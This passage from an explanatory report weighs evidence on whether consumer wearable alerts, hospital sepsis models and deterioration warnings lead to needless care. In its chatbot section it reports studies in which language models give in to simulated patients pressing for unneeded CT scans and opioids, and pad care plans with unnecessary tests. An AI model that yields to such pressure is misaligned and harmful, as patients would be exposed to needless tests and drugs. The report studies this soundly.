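The trial is limited evidence about alerts, however. Patients made the recordings themselves, typically 170 over the year, and sent only about 2% of them for review. Unlike a healthy person who gets an unexpected notification, they had a known disease that often returns after treatment and a clinic that expected to hear from them. The trial was also small, and patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected whether they went to hospital. Still, it had a randomised comparison group, unlike the studies that found more health care use.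 In the EQUAL trial of older people without known atrial fibrillation, watch wearers did not visit emergency departments more often either.

### Apple's blood pressure notifications

Hypertension is far more common than atrial fibrillation, so hypertension alerts could send many more people to their doctors. Apple's feature has a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, which Lin converts to likelihood ratios. An alert multiplies the odds that someone has hypertension by 5.35, and not getting an alert multiplies them by 0.64.

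In an analysis by Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania, Adam Bress of the University of Utah and their colleagues, an alert was right 47% of the time for people under 30 and 81% of the time for those aged 60 and over. The survey sample represented 127 million American adults. ConsultantLive reports that 69% of alerts would be correct overall, and that 14% of people under 30 have undiagnosed hypertension. Particle.news' *JAMA Analysis Finds Apple Watch Hypertension Alerts Miss Most Cases* gives the undiagnosed share among people aged 60 and over as 45%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of people.

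| Per 1,000 wearers | Under 30 | All ages | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed hypertension | 140 | 295 | 450 |
| Get a correct alert | 58 | 121 | 185 |
| Get a false alert | 66 | 54 | 42 |
| Have hypertension but get no alert | 82 | 174 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension after no alert | 9% | 21% | 34% |

If all 127 million adults wore the watch, about 15 million would get a correct alert and 7 million a false one. Seven million is a lot of people to send to a doctor, but a false alert should be easy to deal with. The week of home measurements that Apple recommends costs little and carries no medical risk, and someone whose readings are normal may not need an appointment.

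Overdiagnosis is also less of a concern than with heart recorders, because the feature is better at detecting severe cases. Apple found that it caught 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension, the more serious kind, but only 30% of those with stage 1. The extra cases found by continuous heart monitoring, by contrast, tend to be the mildest.

Cohen is more worried about the people who get no alert. She told Healthcare Brew (2026) that several patients had responded to a diagnosis of hypertension by saying, "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" Someone over 60 who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension (see table). Apple warns users during set-up that the watch will miss some cases, but Cohen's patients had evidently not taken this in. A lower alert threshold for hypertension might be worth the extra false alerts.

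All these estimates come from Apple's accuracy figures. Cohen and Bress's analysis did not follow people who received an alert, so it cannot show how many bought a cuff, went straight to a doctor or started medication they did not need.

### Google's Health Guardian and the wellness label

In August 2026, Google announced Health Guardian, a group of features for its Pixel Watch and Fitbit Air. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) lists four new ones. Three produce monthly summaries of blood pressure trends, sleep breathing quality and insulin resistance, a reduced response to the hormone insulin that can lead to diabetes. The fourth, Breathing Emergency Detection, looks for a dangerous fall in blood oxygen and can call emergency services if the wearer does not respond. The group also includes some alerts Google already offered, such as irregular rhythm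 notifications (HLTH, 2026).

The public evidence for these features is uneven. Google has published an article in Nature on how well its insulin resistance model agrees with blood tests. It trained the model on more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million users. For blood pressure trends, the announcement refers to a Fitbit study but gives no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. Doctors can estimate how likely an Apple notification is to be right, but the announcement doesn't give them enough information to do this for a Google summary that shows blood pressure trending upwards.

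American regulation helps explain the difference. The FDA regulates a product according to what its maker intends it to do. Software sold to detect a disease is generally a medical device, and the company needs the FDA's permission to market it, while software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is exempt from device regulation. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance so that some devices that estimate blood pressure with an optical sensor can count as wellness products, if the company does not offer the results for medical use.

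Apple says its feature looks for signs of hypertension, so it ran a validation study and obtained FDA clearance. Google says its blood pressure trends are intended for general wellness and are not a "prescreener for hypertension". But Google also suggests in its announcement that users who see a persistent rise could check it with a home monitor or consult a health professional, which is much the same advice Apple gives. How a company describes its feature's purpose determines how much evidence it has to provide, but may make little difference to a worried user or their doctor.

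Breathing Emergency Detection differs because it can start a cascade of care without anyone deciding to seek it. Google warns that body weight, disturbed breathing during sleep and wrist tattoos may make false alarms more likely. A false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who is well. The feature has a CE mark, which allows Google to sell it in the European Union, but no FDA clearance. It will be available only in certain European countries at first.

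### Can a chatbot stop the cascade?

Google also offers an AI health coach that explains the results to users. Good explanations could prevent unnecessary visits by helping people recognize when an alert can wait, but cautious ones could lead even more people to get tested.

An Israeli study published in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026 is encouraging on this point. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and their colleagues tested six language models on 225 written cases. They based the cases on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments that do patients little good (Blizovsky, 2026, on the science site Hayadan). In some cases the patient did not need the test or treatment, and in others the researchers added details that justified it.

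The models recommended a test 5.4% of the time when the patient did not need one, and wrongly advised against it 0.6% of the time when the patient did. They do not seem to recommend tests automatically, and they rarely limit testing by withholding care that patients need.

Some results were much worse than the average, though. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models recommended unnecessary ECGs for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and unnecessary ultrasounds of small thyroid lumps in 42.8%. An ECG is the obvious next test after a heart alert, and a small lump that a doctor finds by chance is a classic start to a care cascade. On identical cases, the share of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% to 80% depending on the chatbot.

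None of the cases involved a watch alert. An ECG that would otherwise be wasteful for a low-risk person may be sensible after an alert, because the alert is new information. The 5.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI would give bad advice about alerts.

The study also did not test what happens when a patient insists. Ariel told the Israeli news site ynet (2026) that models have become much better at holding to their advice when they recognise a possible danger, but that people can still persuade them to change it. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested language models with simulated emergency patients who pressed for scans and drugs they did not need. The models gave in to 44% of requests for CT scans, compared with 27% of requests for opioid painkillers. The researchers suspect that models give more weight to immediate dangers than to delayed ones. If so, they may be least able to resist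 when a frightened watch owner asks for an extra test, because the test seems harmless and any harm comes later.

Another study from October 2026 found much less restraint. Researchers gave 20 language models 200 doctors' notes from clinics and emergency departments and asked for a care plan for each patient. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. In the roughly two-thirds of cases where the physician had ordered no diagnostic tests, the models added tests 45% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the models to be careful with money reduced the excess but did not remove it.

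Some of the additions were justified, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The large difference from 5.4% is most likely due to how the questions were framed. Each Israeli case was about one particular test or treatment, while the American researchers asked what to do next. A model that seldom approves a bad test when the case is about that test may still suggest several when it has to draw up a plan. Someone who has just had an alert is more likely to ask what to do next than to ask about a particular test.

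In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most language models did about as well as physicians on standard cases, but several recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did. Superficial changes in how a patient described the problem could also alter the models' advice.

The researchers who compared the costs concluded that a clinician who has seen the patient should decide what to order, and that using the models without a clinician could lead to the full excess cost they measured. A chatbot can't order a blood test, so a doctor will usually still get to decide what to order after a consumer alert. But by then the patient has already booked the appointment and may arrive with a list of tests.

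## Do hospital sepsis alerts lead to needless treatment?

Sepsis alerts probably cause some needless treatment, but it is unclear how much, because the main studies counted antibiotics mostly in patients who turned out to have sepsis. Most alerts are false, even with newer software. The largest randomised trial tested a simple rule, not machine learning. It found fewer deaths after statistical adjustment, but also more cases of a gut infection that antibiotics can cause.

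### The risks of waiting and of treating

Doctors who suspect sepsis usually start broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria, before tests confirm it. Growing bacteria from a blood sample can take days, which may be too long to wait. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that linked each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

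A patient without an infection runs the risks of sepsis treatment without benefiting from it. Antibiotics can kill normal gut bacteria and let *Clostridioides difficile* take over, which causes diarrhoea and is sometimes fatal. Intravenous fluids can also be dangerous, as they might have been for Adam Hart's patient. Each course of antibiotics also favours resistant bacteria, which may harm other people later. *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Ford, Nemati and colleagues, 2026) reports that resistance contributes to nearly five million deaths a year worldwide.

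Ford and colleagues point to growing evidence that only patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, need antibiotics within an hour, and that doctors can safely take longer with lower-risk patients. An early alert may therefore help a patient with mild sepsis much less than the 4% figure suggests.

American payment rules make such distinctions difficult. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, judges hospitals on a standard called SEP-1, which calls for antibiotics within three hours for every patient who meets its criteria for severe sepsis. Many people without an infection also meet those criteria. Ford and colleagues say that hospitals used more broad-spectrum antibiotics after SEP-1 came in, without a clear fall in deaths. Hospitals' results on the standard now also count towards a scheme that redistributes 2% of their Medicare payments for inpatients.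 The payment rule can therefore lead hospitals to overtreat even without AI, and it may explain some of the needless treatment that follows an alert.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Dutta and colleagues show what a hospital gives up when it raises or lowers its alert threshold. They ran a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the company behind Stanford's deterioration score, on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Staff did not see the scores. The table converts the results into patients per 1,000 visits, about 29 of which involved sepsis.

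| Per 1,000 visits | Low threshold (a score of 9) | Higher threshold (catches 60% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 24 | 18 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 188 | about 70 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 11% | 20% |

The low threshold catches about seven more patients with sepsis and flags nearly 120 more people who do not have it. That is roughly 18 extra false alerts for each extra case, calculated before rounding.

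Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die and each hour's delay in treatment raises that rate by 4%, or 0.4 percentage points. By this rough calculation, treating 250 extra patients an hour sooner would prevent one death, but staff would also receive about 4,500 extra false alerts. The benefit would be larger if the alerts saved several hours, and smaller if staff would have spotted many of the cases anyway.

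Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what staff do after a false alert. If a nurse checks the patient and moves on, 4,500 false alerts take up staff time but do little medical harm. If each one leads to a course of antibiotics, preventing one death could cause a great deal of illness. A hospital that treats automatically therefore needs a higher alert threshold than one that sends someone to check.

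Epic's model was not reliable enough at any threshold for clinicians to treat patients based on the score alone. Dutta and colleagues found that even at high scores, which few patients reached, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. They warn that relying on the score alone, at a threshold low enough to catch most cases, could lead to overtreatment of most flagged patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

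Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used electronic records to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and tested it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

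University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on 38,455 admissions at their own hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), became the standard example for critics of medical AI. At the threshold they used, the model flagged 6,971 admissions (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the flagged admissions involved sepsis.

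Senior researcher Karandeep Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that they would have needed 109 assessments per sepsis case if they had responded to every alert.

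Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold that flagged many patients and had not tuned the model to their hospital. The company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team, while a higher one with fewer false positives would suit ordinary doctors and nurses (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

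The figure of 183 comes from the Michigan study and counts the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic was right that these were the patients who stood to gain, since an alert adds little for someone already on treatment, but they made up only one in 38 of the patients flagged. The higher threshold Epic recommended for doctors and nurses would have reduced false alerts, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would then have missed even more.

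Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Much of the gap came from how each defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

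A later Michigan study suggested that the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which staff enter only once they suspect an infection. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researcher Jenna Wiens said such data might encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. When her team counted only predictions made before treatment began, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, Dutta and colleagues report. Alerts that only reflect a doctor's existing suspicion cannot speed up treatment, but they may not cause much needless treatment either.

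The original model's performance also varied between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that performance estimates from independent tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could not assume that Epic's or Michigan's figures would apply to its own patients.

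### Is the revised model better?

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version beat the original on every measure at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

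The new version also seems to detect some cases before doctors do. Among the cases it caught, it typically reached the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, a sign that organs may be short of oxygen. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that it stayed accurate when they used only predictions from before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but its AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test.

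Most alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

Even these accuracy figures may be slightly too high because of how researchers identify sepsis in electronic records. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if their organs were failing and staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the records will show a case of sepsis and the false alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis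 rates did not rise noticeably after the hospitals switched models, so the effect was probably small.

Neither study counted antibiotics that patients received because of a false alert, or tested whether the new model saves lives.

### Trials of machine-learning alerts

Randomised trials have shown that machine-learning alerts can help patients get antibiotics sooner. In one, at a Thai emergency department, researchers randomly assigned whole shifts to use either a machine-learning sepsis alert or conventional scores. Bignami, Berdini and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, report that 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the conventional-score group. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%.

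However, the median wait for antibiotics was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving a few minutes can bring many patients under a one-hour cutoff without changing their care much. These results also don't measure how many people without sepsis got antibiotics.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes an American trial that found a larger gain. Researchers at one emergency department randomly assigned patients to standard care or to a machine-learning warning that also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the warning group spent an average of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Involving the pharmacist may have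 mattered as much as the prediction. All 598 patients in the analysis had sepsis, so the result does not show what happened to people the software flagged by mistake.

Scott and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial of software that predicts septic shock. In this design, every site starts without the software and switches to it in random order. Results with and without the software differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. In a wider review of machine-learning tools that nurses help to use, Kosmidis and colleagues similarly found that several studies with a proper comparison group showed no clear effect.

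Data on needless antibiotics are lacking, but researchers can collect them. In the trial of the neonatal sepsis monitor, the researchers counted blood cultures and days of antibiotics for every baby, including those without sepsis.

### The SCREEN trial

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, in which the researchers counted some of the harms. The trial, called SCREEN, analysed 60,055 admissions to five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards began using the alerts in stages, and the software ran silently on wards that had not yet started.

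The alert tested in SCREEN used a fixed rule called qSOFA, not AI. If a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) within 12 hours, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were to assess the patient and consider tests, fluids and antibiotics. The trial is still relevant because a false alert from a machine-learning model could prompt the same response.

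The table shows the main results as reported by Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises critical care trials. The last column gives the effect adjusted for differences between wards and periods. A ratio below 1 favours the alerts.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 admissions with alerts | Per 1,000 admissions without alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 32 | 31 | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
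| New *C. difficile* infection | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New bacteria resistant to several drugs | 18 | 20 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 45 | 36 | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| Emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest | 10 | 6 | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |

The raw death rates were almost identical, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. There was good reason to adjust, because the alert group would probably have had more deaths if the alerts had done nothing. Wards switched to the alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. More patients in the alert group also had weakened immune systems. But the size of the benefit depends on how well the statistical model allowed for the pandemic, which is hard to check.

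If the adjusted results are right, the alerts prevented about five deaths and caused one or two *C. difficile* infections for every 1,000 admissions. Most doctors would accept that exchange. The increases in kidney treatment and emergency calls are more worrying, because the alerts were meant to prevent organ failure. These increases might result from more aggressive treatment, or from illness that the adjustment did not fully account for.

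Patients who triggered an alert got more treatment when staff could see it. On wards with visible alerts, 80.8% of these patients started a new antibiotic during their stay, compared with 72.2% where alerts were silent. Within 12 hours of the alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8%. This is the clearest evidence that sepsis alerts lead to more treatment, but the figures combine patients with and without sepsis, so they do not show how much of the extra treatment was needless.

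The increase in antibiotics is less clear across the whole trial. On wards with visible alerts, 14.6% of patients triggered one, compared with 17.6% on the silent wards, so the two groups of flagged patients may have differed. About 118 patients per 1,000 admissions triggered an alert and started a new antibiotic on the wards with visible alerts, compared with 127 on the silent ones. Patients in the two groups also averaged nearly the same number of days without antibiotics (83.8 and 83.9 out of 90). Together with the small fall in resistant bacteria, these figures suggest that the alerts did not cause a large overall rise in antibiotic use. The alerts may have led doctors to treat some patients sooner or to concentrate treatment on flagged patients.

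### TREWS and COMPOSER

Proponents of AI most often cite TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed it, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and required a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the researchers analysed, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025, in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*).

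This comparison cannot show that TREWS saved lives, because every patient in it had an alert. The researchers compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with the rest, and the two groups may differ in ways that affect survival. A doctor will confirm an alert quickly when the patient has a fever and an obvious infection. The doctor may hesitate over a patient with several illnesses and confusing symptoms, who is more likely to die even with prompt treatment. Alerts may also go unanswered when a ward is short of staff, which can harm patients in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but a medical record does not capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

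In a companion paper, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed only 38% of those, so about one alert in three ended in a confirmed suspicion of sepsis. That is a higher yield than Epic's model achieved, although a clinician's confirmation does not prove that a patient had sepsis. The result also shows that requiring clinicians to make a decision can filter out many false alerts before anyone starts treatment.

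The researchers did not show what happened after doctors dismissed an alert, so the filter is not good evidence against needless treatment. The main result covers only patients with sepsis, about one in 86 of those monitored, so it does not show whether antibiotic use rose or fell among the rest.

When a patient's data are too unusual or incomplete for a reliable prediction, COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, labels the case indeterminate and sends no alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes this feature as designed to reduce false positives.

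Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two of the university's emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive COMPOSER's alerts. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than their statistical model predicted without the alerts (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). More patients also received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments. But the study had no comparison hospital, and the period with alerts lasted only about five months. It also included only patients with sepsis, so it could not show whether the alerts led to needless antibiotics for patients without it.

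Overdiagnosis can also make an alert look successful in studies that look only at patients with sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 people and 10 die. It then introduces an alert, and doctors also diagnose sepsis in 25 people with mild infections who would have recovered anyway. If 10 people still die, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 10% to 8%, although the alert has saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a before-and-after study of Epic's original model by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. COMPOSER's result could have the same problem. SCREEN avoids it by counting deaths among everyone admitted to the wards.

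Some machine-learning alerts have had little effect. Giannini (2019) reports on one that flagged few patients, and about 29% of its alerts were correct. After its introduction, staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and gave slightly more fluids, but deaths did not change significantly. The alert did not cause widespread overtreatment, but it missed about three-quarters of cases.

### Could the same scores help doctors withhold antibiotics?

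Ford and colleagues propose that hospitals use sepsis scores for antimicrobial stewardship, which aims to limit antibiotics to patients who need them. A high score would still prompt immediate treatment, while a low score would support watching the patient until test results come back, and the software would record the reason for waiting. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they fear missing a case, so a documented low risk might make it easier for them to wait.

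They cite a study in which two deep-learning models sorted patients by their risk of sepsis and of shock. Patients who probably had sepsis were much more likely to survive if they received antibiotics. Among those with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, modest delays were not associated with more deaths. This fits the proposal, but the study was not a trial, and doctors may have delayed treatment in patients who looked well in ways the models did not measure.

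A low score may also fail to rule out sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspect it. At the Oregon hospital in Wong and colleagues' study, 97% of patients whom Epic's revised model did not flag were free of sepsis. But only 6% of all patients there had sepsis, so most patients without an alert were bound to be free of it. Suppose a doctor is considering antibiotics for a group of patients of whom 30% have sepsis. If the model is equally accurate for them, only 84% of those without an alert will be free of sepsis. Hospitals would need a much lower cut-off for withholding treatment than for sending an alert.

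Better software might make the proposal safer. Ford and colleagues say their group has used large language models to reduce false positives from a deep-learning sepsis model in patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. Several of them work on such systems, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge, however, that models can have high false-positive rates and that hospitals still need to test the approach prospectively. They also want Medicare to let the deadline for antibiotics vary with the patient's risk. Under SEP-1's single deadline, a hospital could still lose money if a doctor waits because a patient's score is low.

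## Do general deterioration warnings save lives or only add interventions?

General deterioration warnings usually lead to more care, and two large randomised trials of AI versions also found fewer deaths. Neither trial could show how many of the extra interventions were unnecessary, and the fall in deaths is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Most of the other favourable results come from hospitals that compared patients before and after introducing the software. A simpler alert for kidney injury brought no overall benefit and may have harmed patients at two hospitals.

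### What a warning sets in motion

A general deterioration warning means only that a patient is likely to get seriously worse soon, from any cause. Clinicians must first work out what is wrong, whereas a sepsis alert points to one condition with a standard treatment.

The mildest response to a warning is a bedside review, in which a nurse or doctor examines the patient and may order tests. Staff can also call a rapid response team. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality among patients* defines this as an emergency team of intensive care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists who treat deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital. The team may treat the patient on the ward or arrange a transfer to intensive care.

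The share of rapid response calls that end in a transfer to intensive care varies widely between hospitals. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes 4,581 patients seen by a rapid response team, of whom 49.5% went to intensive care and 22% died in hospital. In European studies covered by *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe*, the share transferred ranged from 20.7% to 72%, partly because the types of team differed. In a Korean study, it was 7.4%. The same warning could therefore lead to many more intensive care admissions in one hospital than in another.

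Some of the events the software predicts are decisions by staff. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team, according to The Hospitalist. If a warning prompts a nurse to call the team, the call counts as a correct prediction, even if the patient would have been fine without it. Deaths are a better test of whether the warnings help.

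### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is an early warning system based on how nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes than hospital rules require. They may have noticed paler skin or slight confusion before the patient's blood pressure or pulse changes. A machine-learning model uses these record-keeping patterns to estimate the risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see. They can click on the icon for details, but it does not interrupt them or require them to do anything.

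*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which Nature Medicine published in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States to show the icon or not. Each of the two health systems took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

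The table converts the trial's counts into rates. Each patient appears only under the first of these events that they had.

| First event | Per 1,000 stays with CONCERN | Per 1,000 stays without it | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 44 | 57 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 15.3 | 13.5 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

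Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. NEJM Clinician gives death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, which would mean one death prevented for every 250 patients. These raw rates overstate CONCERN's benefit, because intensive care units made up 12 of the 37 units without the icon and 9 of the 37 with it. After the researchers adjusted for time in intensive care and other differences, the reduction in deaths was 36% instead of 42%.

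Patients in the CONCERN group also went home sooner, but the difference was smaller than first reported. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced that the system had shortened the average stay by more than half a day. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of surveillance trials by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a later correction that puts the adjusted reduction at 4%, or about seven hours of a week-long stay.

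A bigger problem is how the researchers counted deaths. They counted only each patient's first event, so someone who moved to intensive care on Monday and died there on Wednesday counted as a transfer, not a death. If the icon got dying patients into intensive care sooner, recorded deaths would fall and transfers would rise even if no one was saved.

This probably explains only part of the result. Applying the hazard ratios to the rates without CONCERN gives about three fewer deaths and three more transfers per 1,000 stays. The change in labels could account for the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died in hospital. Fewer than one in four of the 4,581 patients seen by a rapid response team died. But the transferred patients may have been sicker than that group as a whole, so a count of all deaths, including those after a transfer, is needed to settle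 the question.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the events it counted. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a patient's family. If the order was written and the patient then died, the death would be excluded from the CONCERN group's figures, while a similar death on a unit without the icon might still count.

Even so, the icon could plausibly save lives without adding new medical information, by alerting doctors to what nurses already suspect. Critics faulted Epic's original sepsis model for partly repeating what doctors already suspected. CONCERN is designed to pass on nurses' suspicions, which its developers argue doctors often miss or discount.

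### Were the extra transfers needless?

The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists unplanned transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that the system was meant to prevent. When transfers rose instead, Rossetti and colleagues argued that early transfer lets doctors treat patients before it is too late. The argument is reasonable, since they cite earlier research linking delayed transfer to more deaths, but they made it after seeing the result.

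Yin and colleagues warn against treating transfers to intensive care as inherently good or bad. Fewer transfers can mean that staff prevented patients from getting worse or avoided unnecessary intensive care, while more transfers can mean that staff recognised danger earlier. A transfer is unnecessary only if the patient would have done just as well on the ward, which nobody can observe for an individual patient.

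Researchers could better judge whether the extra transfers were needed by recording what happened after each one. If most of the extra patients soon needed a ventilator or drugs to keep up their blood pressure, the transfers were probably justified. Many were probably needless if most of these patients received only care that a ward could provide and left the next day, although close observation has some value too. Yin and colleagues recommend considering transfers together with deaths, cardiac arrests and treatment for failing organs.

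CONCERN found only about three extra transfers per 1,000 stays, which limits how much over-intervention there could have been, even if every one was needless. If the fall in deaths is real, most doctors would accept that many needless transfers. But it is unlikely that every extra transfer saved a life, so much of the benefit would have to come from treatment on the wards, such as earlier antibiotics or closer observation.

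The harm from these warnings also depends on how many intensive care beds are free. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial favourably for JournalFeed, advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system. When the unit is full, an extra transfer can delay admission for someone sicker. A trial of ward patients would not detect that harm if the sicker patient was on another ward or in the emergency department.

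### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Taiwanese trial of a different source of warnings, a deep-learning model that uses an ordinary hospital ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. In the alert group, physicians received an AI report on the ECG and a warning message if the patient's risk was higher than that of 95% of the people on whom the scale was based. About one in ten emergency and hospital patients exceeded that threshold, because they were sicker than average.

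Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in the hazard of death to almost none. As one would expect, the benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard was 31% lower with the alerts.

High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. As in CONCERN, more treatment accompanied fewer deaths. The Taiwanese study counted every death within 90 days, including deaths after a move to intensive care, so it is better evidence than CONCERN that earlier or more intensive treatment can save lives. However, the researchers acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alerts worked.

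The trial's reduction in heart disease deaths among high-risk patients is almost implausibly large. In the alert group, 0.2% of these patients died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a reduction of more than 90%. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly two deaths against 19. With so few deaths, chance could have exaggerated the effect considerably.

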